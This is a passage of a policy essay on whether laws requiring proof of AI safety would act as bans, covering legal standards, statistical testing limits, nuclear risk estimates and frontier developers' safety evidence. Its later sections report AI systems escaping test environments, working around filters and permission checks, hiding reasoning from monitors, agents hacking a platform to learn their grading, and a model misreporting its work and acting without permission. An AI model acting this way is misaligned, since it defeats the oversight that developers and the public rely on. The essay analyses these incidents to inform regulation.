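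But ending a halt might be hard. Bostrom lists ways that a temporary pause could turn into a permanent ban. One is procrastination, as when a swimmer keeps putting off getting into cold water. Whoever is in charge at any given time might be healthy enough to prefer waiting. Governments would also need a strong apparatus to enforce the halt, and they might keep it. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to hold more than 16 top AI chips, worth about $500,000, outside monitored facilities, and would have intelligence agencies check on researchers.

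Ball fears a society in which a small group controls the most powerful tools, a protected middle class lives off its privileges, and most people have little say. He thinks that licensing AI would make this substantially more likely. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could put a superintelligence in the hands of between one and ten people. Both dangers are plausible. The economic theory gives no way to choose between them, because a policy can also do irreversible harm, and a bad institution that becomes permanent removes options just as a dam does.

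A halt in one country might also achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries agreed to stop, it would take perhaps a couple of years for someone else to catch up. Winter and Bullock think giving extinction overwhelming weight is sound in theory, but they doubt that restricting AI in democracies would reduce the risk if authoritarian states carried on. So the irreversibility argument is much stronger for a global halt than for an American law. A national law could still reduce the risk if the delay gave researchers time to find better safeguards, or if other countries followed.

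A last objection is that with enough future people, a tiny probability can justify anything. Haggstrom quotes Bostrom's 2013 claim that cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. That requires about 10 million billion future people. On those numbers, a halt that led to 6 million deaths would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by 6 in 10 billion, an effect nobody could measure. Haggstrom, who is critical of rapid AI development, was very uneasy about politicians taking such claims literally. The same calculation could rule out the halt if there were a slightly larger chance that the AI it blocked would have prevented a fatal pandemic.

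This objection works against anyone who accepts Ball's 0.01% and relies on distant generations to justify a halt, but not against Scher and colleagues, who start from 10%. That figure would justify strong precautions for the sake of the people already alive.

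## How much proof the wording of a law demands

Someone who accepts the case for precaution still has to turn it into a statute, and a few words can decide whether any company ever gets permission. The table lists wordings that lawmakers have tried for other dangers, roughly from the weakest to the strictest.

| Wording | Where it applies | What has satisfied it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | Negligence law | Doing what a sensible company would do, often shown by industry practice |
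| No unreasonable risk | American laws on chemicals and car safety | For many new chemicals, predictions based on similar molecules |
| Risk as low as reasonably practicable | British workplace and nuclear safety | Showing that any further precaution would cost grossly more than it was worth |
| Reasonable assurance of adequate protection | American nuclear licensing | Cautious design rules and analyses of possible accidents |
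| Reasonable certainty of no harm | American rules on food additives and pesticide residues | Animal tests, with a limit usually 100 times below the highest harmless dose |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Criminal trials | Testimony and physical evidence that convince a jury |
| Zero risk | The Delaney Clause on substances that cause cancer | Suitable tests that find no cancer |

The order is only rough, because the phrases measure different things. "Reasonable care" is about how a company behaves, "unreasonable risk" is about how much danger remains, and "beyond a reasonable doubt" is about how sure someone must be. A law could require proof beyond a reasonable doubt that a company took reasonable care.

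The middle phrases are also less precise than they sound. In 2009 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said that "reasonable assurance" was a matter of technical judgment, not 95% confidence or any other percentage. In Britain, "reasonably practicable" sets no fixed limit on risk, though official guidance treats a yearly chance of death above 1 in 10,000 as normally intolerable for members of the public. Licensing laws don't seem to use "beyond a reasonable doubt", the pause letter's phrase, so there is little evidence of how a safety regulator would apply it.

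### The Delaney Clause

The clearest example of wording that acted as a ban is the Delaney Clause, which Congress added to the law on food additives in 1958 and to the law on colorings in 1960. Companies already had to show that an additive was safe, and under the clause no additive could count as safe if any dose caused cancer in people or animals.

Congress left out a threshold because nobody knew how to set one. In 1960 the health secretary, Arthur Flemming, testified that nobody could say "how to establish a safe dose of any cancer-producing substance". He promised to ask Congress for more discretion once scientists could. Lawmakers thus accepted much the same point that critics make about AI, that nobody knows how to show safety, and concluded that they should forbid the substance for now.

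*Public Citizen v. Young*, decided by the D.C. Circuit in 1987, concerned two dyes that the FDA wanted to allow in cosmetics although both had caused cancer in laboratory animals. Scientists put a user's lifetime risk of cancer at no more than 1 in 9 million for Red No. 19 and 1 in 19 billion for Orange No. 17. If all 240 million or so Americans had used the orange dye for life, there would have been at most about 1 chance in 80 of one extra cancer case. The same use of the red dye might have caused up to 27 cases.

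The FDA argued that the law allowed an exception for trivial risks. The judges agreed that the risks were trivial, but ruled "with some reluctance" that Congress had left no room for an exception. They saw that the rule could even make people less safe. A company that couldn't use a dye with a 1 in 20 million risk of cancer might switch to one that was poisonous in another way and twice as dangerous.

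The judges still found the rule understandable, partly because members of Congress thought colorings had almost no value. One congressman said they offered nothing but "eye appeal". That reason doesn't apply to frontier AI, where mistakenly refusing a system could deprive people of large benefits.

Five years later, another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, applied the clause to four pesticides in *Les v. Reilly* (1992). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved them before anyone knew they caused cancer, then kept them approved because the risk was negligible. The court said that only Congress could change the rule. After the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, EPA officials said at least 32 pesticides might lose their approval, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*. The clause covered residues that became concentrated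 in processed food, not those on raw crops. But the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted that the EPA's policy was to cancel a pesticide's approval for the raw crop too if it couldn't be approved for processed food.

In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause and gave them a new standard. Cross, in *The Consequences of Consensus*, calls this change perhaps the most striking part of the new law. The EPA now needs "reasonable certainty" that a residue will do no harm, and for substances that cause cancer it has generally accepted a lifetime risk of about 1 in a million. Flemming's temporary rule had applied to pesticides for 38 years, and it still covers other additives and colorings.

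The clause banned only the food additives that failed the tests. Most passed, but better science made more substances fail. The cosmetics industry told the D.C. Circuit that in 1958 scientists knew of four substances that caused cancer in humans, and that by 1978 they knew of 37, plus over 500 that caused it in animals. A law that barred any AI model found capable of helping even slightly to make a biological weapon would probably work the same way, because both the models and the tests for that capability would keep improving.

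Even this clause needed officials to act on it. Shaheen writes that the FDA banned Red No. 3 from cosmetics in 1990 but still allowed it in food and medicines. The agency did not revoke its approval for those uses until January 2025, after a consumer group petitioned it, and it gave food companies two more years to comply.

### When "safe" does not mean free of risk

American courts don't usually read safety laws this strictly. In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a workplace limit on benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukemia at high doses. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit from 10 parts per million of air to 1 without direct evidence that exposure at 10 caused leukemia. Its policy was to assume that no dose was safe unless industry clearly proved otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that companies could manage.

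Justice Stevens wrote that "safe" is not the same as "risk-free", since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. OSHA first had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. He considered a 1 in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly not significant, but thought a reasonable person might well act on a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from gasoline vapor. He let the agency decide where a risk becomes significant within that millionfold range.

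An industry witness estimated that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is at most about 1 death per 2,000 workers, half of Stevens's 1 in 1,000. The opinion doesn't say whether that would be enough.

Congress had already softened the law by changing one word. An early draft said that no employee should suffer "any" impairment of health. Senator Peter Dominick, thinking of mosquitoes in Florida, asked, "How in the world are we ever going to live up to that?" The final law uses "material" instead of "any".

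The Benzene decision helps defenders of affirmative safety requirements, since it suggests that a court would not read a bare duty to make AI "safe" as a demand for zero risk. It helps them less on the burden of proof, because Stevens noted that Congress sometimes makes a company prove that a substance is safe but wouldn't assume that it had done so in this case. The decision also has limited authority, because only four of the nine justices supported his reading of "safe" and only three supported the part on the burden of proof. OSHA adopted the 1 part per million limit again in 1987, after estimating the risk.

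### Strict words that companies work around

The people who apply a strict rule may quietly relax it if nobody goes to court to enforce it. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes European rules that require medical device makers to reduce risks "as far as possible". An international standard had treated this much like "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company consider cost. The European Commission objected in 2010, and a revised standard left no room for economic considerations.

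But a company can nearly always add one more safety measure, and the bodies that certify devices complained that nobody knew where to stop. Some consultants told clients to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. In practice, certifiers came to accept "state of the art" risk management as proof, and that phrase seems to have meant something close to good industry practice. So companies could satisfy wording near the strict end of the table with evidence near the weak end.

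The Commission's first draft of the AI Act used the phrase "as far as possible" for high-risk systems. Fraser and Bello y Villarino called this unworkable and argued for adding a reasonableness test. The final Act requires companies to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible" and the remaining risk to be "acceptable", so someone must still decide what is acceptable.

### SB 1047, from "exclude the possibility" to "reasonable care"

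California's SB 1047 went through several of these wordings in about six months. The March 2024 version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed, called for developers to make a "positive safety determination" before training. To make one, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to one, allowing for a safety margin and for changes that outside experts might later make to the model. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone cause mass casualties or $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

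A developer had to make that determination only to skip safeguards such as strong security and a way to shut the model down. A developer that couldn't make it could still train and release a model with the safeguards in place, unless an "unreasonable risk" remained, which was a much weaker standard. If the determination had been a condition for training, the bill would have come close to a ban on the most capable models.

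Critics still attacked the bill as a threat to the industry. Dean Ball called it "California's Effort to Strangle AI". Jeremy Howard's objection about misuse had some merit for models that anyone can download, because their developers had to consider what skilled strangers might do with them. Developers also had to certify their determinations under penalty of perjury, so a mistake could have serious consequences.

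In April legislators renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" (California Legislature, *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). *Thoughts on SB 1047* explained that few companies would need to argue for one from scratch, because a developer could get the exemption if its model was weaker than one that already had it. A later draft from the California Legislature replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance". In June an Assembly committee's analysis (California State Assembly, *SB 1047*) proposed dropping the exemption. Some supporters regretted this because developers of weaker models would lose an easy way to comply.

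In August the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the groups sponsoring the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the wording changed because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. Wiener also removed the penalty of perjury and limited fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat.

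The change mattered because reasonable assurance depends on how safe the model is, while reasonable care depends on how the company acted. After 30,000 tasks without an accident, there was only a 26% chance that Tern's accident rate was below 1 in 100,000. That is hardly reasonable assurance that it meets such a limit. But the same 30,000 tasks could still show reasonable care if a sensible company wouldn't have tested more.

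Anthropic, which had suggested many of the changes, now cautiously favored the bill, according to the IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. SC Media quoted two other critics who still objected. The investor Martin Casado called the amendments "window dressing", and another critic asked of reasonable care, "Who evaluates this?" Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* replied that reasonable care is the default standard in common law and that nobody would have to "prove" anything. He was right that the bill's wording no longer supported calling it a ban. But the question about who evaluates reasonable care was fair, because a weaker standard leaves more for the judge to decide.

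The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, in the version both houses passed, still required developers to write a safety protocol and have a way to shut a model down before they began training it. It also still barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. His main objection was that it singled out large, expensive models regardless of how people used them, so the veto is little evidence of whether developers could have met the standard.

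### The RAISE Act and the cost of missing evidence

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, used a similar phrase. It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies, although it covered only developers that had spent over $100 million on training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the bar on deployment and left mostly duties to publish safety plans and report incidents.

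The original bar put the burden of proof on the state, even though it sounds like an affirmative safety requirement. The attorney general would have had to sue and persuade a court that the risk was unreasonable. If nobody could tell how dangerous a model was, the developer would probably have won.

The Toxic Substances Control Act shows that the same phrase can have opposite effects. Before 2016, a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the EPA unless the agency stepped in. Since then, the company has had to wait for the agency to decide, for instance, that the chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk". Congress kept the words "unreasonable risk", but a lack of evidence that used to let a chemical through can now hold it up.

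### Counting to 1 in 100,000

A numerical limit seems to avoid these arguments about wording. Suppose a law sets a risk threshold of 1 failure in 100,000, the strictest limit that Wasil and colleagues suggested, and requires 95% confidence. Tern would have to complete about 300,000 tasks without a failure, assuming that every failure rate was equally likely beforehand. The answer is almost the same without that assumption. If a model fails exactly as often as the limit allows, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is 0.99999^*n*, which falls to 5% at 299,572 trials.

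A quick way to get this answer is to divide 3 by the threshold. A single failure raises the total to about 474,000 trials.

For software, running 300,000 trials may be practical because a developer can run thousands at once, but making them independent is harder. If the developer writes 3,000 scenarios and rewords each one 100 times, and the model responds the same way to all versions of a scenario, the developer has effectively run only 3,000 trials. That supports a limit of about 1 in 1,000.

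Nobody can test for a single worldwide catastrophe this way, because the relevant trial is releasing the system and seeing whether disaster follows. One release without a disaster shows, with 95% confidence, only that the risk was below 95%. A hundred such releases would lower that bound to about 3%, but only if all the systems were equally dangerous, and developers keep making their systems more capable. If the catastrophe is extinction, people will always count zero past failures, because nobody would survive one.

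### How nuclear regulators estimate rare accidents

Nuclear regulators have a milder version of this problem. To show from operating records alone that core damage happens less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, they would need about 30,000 reactor-years without any. All the world's power reactors together have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and that record includes core damage at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima.

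Engineers break an accident into steps and estimate how likely each one is. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 30 years, its backup generators fail 1 time in 1,000, and operators fail to restore power in time on 1 occasion in 10. If those steps are independent, power failures will damage the core about once in 300,000 years. Engineers can test the generators thousands of times to estimate their failure rate without having a meltdown.

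The estimate is accurate only if the list of steps is complete. If a flood once in 1,000 years knocks out both the outside power and the generators, and operators again fail 1 time in 10, floods alone will damage the core once in 10,000 years, 30 times as often as estimated. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power and the tsunami that followed flooded the generators. In 1975, the first big American study of this kind estimated one core meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years. A review group later found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty.

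In the United States, one core-damage event in 10,000 reactor-years is a regulatory benchmark, though people often cite it as if it were the legal limit. The NRC included a similar figure for core melts in a trial policy in 1983. In its final safety goals, in 1986, it instead called for a reactor to add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of accidental death, with a similar goal for cancer. In 1990 the commissioners endorsed the 1 in 10,000 figure as a benchmark for checking progress towards those goals. Staff also use it when they judge proposed changes to a plant.

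The legal test is still adequate protection. The benchmark of a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per reactor per year doesn't by itself decide whether a plant gets or keeps its license. With about 95 American reactors, the benchmark would allow roughly one damaged core per century.

An AI regulator could ask for a similar estimate. A developer might, for example, multiply the chance that a model tries to escape its control, the chance that monitoring misses the attempt, and the chance that nobody can then shut the model down. Developers can test parts of each step. But a model that can fool its testers might also fool the monitors, much as one flood can disable two power supplies. Multiplying the figures would then greatly understate the risk.

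### Which wordings are bans by themselves

Suppose a developer has 300,000 clean trials and good security, but qualified experts put the chance that its model causes a catastrophe anywhere between 0.01% and 10%. A zero-risk rule would block the model's release, whoever runs the agency. "Beyond a reasonable doubt" would almost certainly block it too, unless the law set a very high risk threshold, because an expert who says 10% has given a reason to doubt. A rule that requires direct test evidence of a model before anyone may train it is also a ban, regardless of its other wording, because an untrained model can't be tested.

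"Reasonable certainty of no harm" would probably stop this model as well, since nobody knows the AI equivalent of setting a limit 100 times below a harmless dose, though officials could decide to accept something else. "Reasonable assurance" could either stop the model or allow it. Under "as low as reasonably practicable", the developer might pass by taking every sensible precaution, even if the remaining risk was 10%, unless the regulator also set a ceiling. Under "unreasonable risk", the outcome would depend mostly on who had the burden of proof. Under "reasonable care", the developer could probably release the model if it had tested it as thoroughly as its best rival would.

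Most serious proposals use wordings from this middle group, which would give a lot of power to the officials who apply them. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends giving officials that power at first. It proposes starting mainly with broad principles, such as that frontier systems should be "safe and secure", and adding specific rules as knowledge improves, because detailed rules written now could quickly go out of date. It assumes that regulators have limited expertise but can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules for it.

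A requirement that broad could become a ban or a formality without anyone changing the text. A legislature can narrow that range by setting a risk threshold and saying what kinds of evidence the regulator must accept.

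## What developers can show about their models now

Whether a law's wording would block a frontier model depends on what evidence the developer could give a regulator. The critics' second premise is that no developer can supply adequate evidence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 with a system card, a long document reporting the developer's safety tests, so the premise can be checked against a real model.

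### What a safety case contains

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts:

- the scope: which model the case covers, who can use it, and with what safeguards;
- the objectives: what has to be true for the model to count as safe enough;
- the arguments: why the developer thinks it has met the objectives;
- the evidence: the test results, expert reviews and forecasts behind each argument.

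They sketch an example for a model that anyone can use through a free online account. The objective is to show that the model has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The case allows for about a year of improvements in the tools and prompts that people use with the model, plus some further training. If the model improves by more than that, the developer has to write a new case. Nobody could show such a low risk by counting trials, so the case depends almost entirely on argument.

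A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. The developer has to argue that the outcome is safe, not just that it followed good practice, and reviewers assume the system is unsafe until they are convinced.

Developers can most easily make an "inability" argument, that the model can't do the harm even when skilled testers help it. Once Tern can break into a computer, its developer has to rely instead on safeguards or on Tern's good behavior in tests. The safeguards must work against people who keep looking for ways around them, and the behavior seen in tests may not continue outside them.

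In 2024 Buhl and colleagues thought that developers could rely on inability arguments for the models of the time, but said nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous capabilities. Inability also isn't the same as low risk. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, but warn that direct estimates of rare, novel catastrophes may give only a very broad range. In March 2026 Feakins, Habli and Morgan described the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as "nascent" in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

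### What Anthropic claims about Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (2026) treats the model as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons, but not novel ones. Its inability argument about novel weapons relies on an earlier model. Three weeks before, in its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), Anthropic had judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 couldn't replace the rare experts such a project needs. (Fable and Mythos are the same model, but only vetted users get Mythos, which has looser safeguards.) Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in the tests and shared several of the weaknesses that had supported that judgment. If Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.1, it is probably wrong about Opus 5.5 too.

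Anthropic also makes an inability argument about AI research, where the fear is that a model could help develop its successors faster than people can check them. It says that Opus 5.5 is far from substituting for the company's scientists and engineers, and that its internal measures don't show AI doubling the pace of development for a sustained period. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for both AI research and novel weapons. Updating thresholds may be sensible as scientists learn more, but a legal standard would be worth little if the developer could rewrite it.

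Anthropic relies mostly on safeguards to limit the risk of hacking. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every hacking evaluation in the card, although Anthropic saw no sign that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic also set its filters to block more than necessary while it works to reduce false alarms, and it found no critical way around them. These safeguards matter because, in tests of coding and computer use without them, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated.

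Misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, is the hardest risk to assess. Anthropic says the risk of catastrophic harm from it is "low" and refers readers to the August report, which argues this in eight claims. One is that unnoticed, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Another is that if it did exist, Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent it from causing a catastrophe.

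Suppose "very unlikely" means 1%, "somewhat likely" means 60%, and a catastrophe follows whenever prevention fails. The remaining risk is 40% of 1%, or 1 in 250, which is 400 times the limit Wasil and colleagues suggested. To meet their limit with equally good prevention, "very unlikely" would have to mean 1 in 40,000. These percentages are invented, and a misaligned model might never attempt anything catastrophic. But a regulator applying a numerical threshold couldn't tell from Anthropic's words whether the model met it.

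Anthropic lists several limitations of its argument. Models might act covertly better, or recognize tests more often, than it believes. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger, and some kinds of misalignment might appear only in particular contexts. Anthropic also published the report a month before Opus 5.5 came out, so it had to judge whether the argument still held for the new model.

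### What outsiders checked

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two external evaluators that tested the model before release: Frontier Design and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. METR had access to the model for 10 business days and tested its capabilities on five tasks (METR, 2026). METR was not paid, and Anthropic could review and edit its summary before METR signed off on the text.

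METR looked at whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. According to Anthropic, the external results agreed with its own conclusions. But METR did not try to verify that the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds, and did not assess alignment. Its work therefore gives some independent support to the claim about AI research but none to the claim about misalignment. The approval process in *Certified Safe* would give outsiders far more access than METR had.

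Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself. An external testing partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, but it shows why a regulator might want outsiders to do more of the testing.

Developers can give rates for minor failures that happen often enough to count. Anthropic's monitors caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its responses while Anthropic staff were using it. The limit in Tern's starting rule was a similar number, but it was per task, and a long task can take hundreds of responses. If a task takes 200, a rate of 1 in 10,000 responses means that the behavior occurs in about 2% of tasks. Anthropic's figure also includes only what the monitors noticed.

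### Signs that the evidence is getting weaker

Tests before release can miss failures that appear in longer use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. When OpenAI's staff began using it, the model took unwanted actions that the existing tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added a system that monitors whole sequences of actions. When it replayed some earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access but concluded that no fixed set of tests can cover every behavior.

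This supports critics who say developers learn how a model behaves mainly by using it, though here limited internal use was enough. A rule requiring proof before internal use would have prevented OpenAI from discovering these failures.

Measuring capability has also become harder. METR estimated how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, but said in June 2026 that these estimates were not robust. Without reliable measurements, a developer can't make a convincing inability argument.

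Monitoring works best when a model writes down what it intends to do, for example by writing in its reasoning that it will cheat. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as its models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model "may be harder to monitor".

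Opus 5.5 is more encouraging because it got the best score of any model so far on Anthropic's automated behavior audit. Anthropic had extended its alignment tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modeled on real incidents. But a better score could mean that the model behaves better or that it recognizes tests more often.

The clearest failures came in the summer of 2026. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, trying to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Later disclosures described other agents that communicated with each other despite restrictions or attacked outside software services. Claude models had also escaped testing and breached three companies, according to a headline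 in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Citing such incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic misalignment from "very low" to "low".

Many people who work on AI safety saw the incidents as a failure of alignment, while cybersecurity practitioners mostly blamed the companies for neglecting basic precautions. AI as Normal Technology argues that both groups have made important points. It says known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but controlling more capable agents will take further research.

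The disagreement affects whether requiring proof of safety would amount to a ban. If the main problem was poor security, a developer could produce much of the missing evidence within months by building better barriers and having experts attack them. If the main problem was the models' goals, good barriers would still help, but the developer would have to show that the next model couldn't get past them.

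### OpenAI's proposal and the model it held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training rewards it for good results.) Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to match the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

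The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many of the details. Developers should:

- penalize models that exploit flaws in their training tasks;
- track whether models recognize tests, and set levels at which this blocks further progress;
- keep records of agents' activity that nobody can alter;
- monitor agents live and automatically pause a run before it leads to harm.

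The guidelines include a written case for why a run might go wrong and approval by senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist. They don't cover the use or release of a finished model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that carrying out the whole list would be a huge improvement. But he didn't think it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and said nobody knows how to make one.

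By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. It said the company relied heavily on security during training "because we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". So for now the company's safety argument is mostly about containment.

Soon afterwards, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. This is close to an affirmative safety requirement, but InfoCom notes that they left open how to enforce it and what role governments would have. They wanted to measure capability partly by how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that such scores are hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't verify the ones OpenAI published.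 NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI separately proposed international standards, which it said would not automatically create licensing or mandatory review before release.

OpenAI also decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, that the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two areas. It was more deceptive, and didn't always tell users the truth about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

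GPT-6 Astra passed OpenAI's review and GPT-6.1 Astra, a similar model, didn't. This is evidence against the view that any test would either stop every model or let every model through. It is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. OpenAI also gave up fairly little by holding it back, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old.

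A standard can distinguish between models and still let dangerous ones through. Suppose 20 of every 100 candidate models are dangerous, and a company's tests stop 16 of them, along with 8 of the 80 safe ones. Of the 76 models that pass, 4 are dangerous, or about 5%. For that share to fall to 1 in 100,000, the tests could miss only about 1 in every 28,000 dangerous models. OpenAI's decision shows that its tests can catch a bad model, but not how many they miss. Mowshowitz recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety report for GPT-6 Astra, later resigned and said that AI companies weren't nearly careful enough.

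### Which wordings Opus 5.5 could meet

No regulator appears to have applied the legal wordings to a model like Opus 5.5, so the table is a judgment about how those wordings would probably apply if Anthropic had the burden of proof.

| Harm | Anthropic's main argument | Could plausibly meet | Would probably fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel biological or chemical weapons | The model lacks the ability | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable certainty of no harm |
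| AI research that outpaces human control | The model lacks the ability | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable certainty of no harm |
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Safeguards stop misuse | As low as reasonably practicable | Reasonable certainty of no harm |
| Major cyberattacks | Safeguards stop misuse | As low as reasonably practicable | Reasonable certainty of no harm |
| Catastrophe from misalignment | Severe misalignment is unlikely, and controls would probably contain it | Reasonable care | Reasonable assurance |

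Anthropic's case is strongest where it argues that its models lack a dangerous capability, although it would have to explain why its uncertainty about novel weapons is small enough. For known weapons and cyberattacks, it could point out that its safeguards already block some harmless work, which suggests that stricter ones would block more of it. Whether it could also give reasonable assurance would depend on how well the safeguards held up against attacks by the regulator's own experts.

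For misalignment, Anthropic could show reasonable care by pointing to its tests, monitoring and published limitations, though a court might ask why its models had been able to breach three companies. Reasonable assurance is much harder to claim, because the company has just raised its estimate of the risk after becoming less certain. None of the published evidence would show that any of the five risks is below 1 in 100,000.

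A law that required reasonable assurance against every harm in the table would therefore probably block Opus 5.5 because of misalignment alone, but a law that required it only for novel weapons might allow the model.

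## How regulators have applied proof-of-safety rules

The judgment that "reasonable assurance" would block Opus 5.5 assumes officials would read the phrase fairly strictly. Regulators have applied similar phrases in very different ways, and some have gone from approving almost everything to approving nothing without any change in the law. The table shows how regulators have applied five laws that require proof in advance.

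| Law | What an applicant has to show | Permissions granted |
|---|---|---|
| US Atomic Energy Act, 1954 | "Adequate protection" of public health and safety | 177 construction permits by 1979, then no approval to build until 2012 |
| EU directive on genetically modified organisms, 1990 | Suitable measures to avoid harm to health and the environment | 18 products by October 1998, then none until 2004 |
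| California's nuclear-waste law, 1976 | A demonstrated, federally approved way to dispose of high-level waste | None |
| Wisconsin's mining law, 1998 | One similar mine that ran for 10 years, and one closed for 10 years, without polluting water | None before the repeal took effect in 2018 |
| US drug law, as amended in 1962 | Safety and "substantial evidence" that the drug works | About 465 new drugs from 2015 to 2024 |

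### American nuclear power

Congress has kept the words "adequate protection" in nuclear licensing law since 1954. According to the NRC's *Commercial Nuclear Power Plant Licensing History 1955–2024*, regulators issued 23 construction permits in 1974 alone. After 1979, they approved no new construction for over 30 years. On those figures alone, regulators appear to have turned a flexible phrase into a ban.

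But power companies had stopped ordering reactors. They ordered 41 in 1973, two in 1978 and none in 1979, according to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. Regulators still issued 13 permits in 1978 because they were working through older applications. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than the companies had expected. According to a 1974 government report quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, power companies deferred about half of all nuclear projects in the second half of that year because of worsening finances and lower demand forecasts. In 1975 and 1976 they cancelled nine more reactors than they ordered.

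Some companies gave up reactors they had permission to build. Virginia Electric and Power cancelled two at its Surry site in 1977, and the NRC's *Canceled Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* lists both as holding construction permits. Most of this happened before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Afterward, regulators still let companies finish and run plants, issuing 51 full-power operating licenses between 1980 and 1996.

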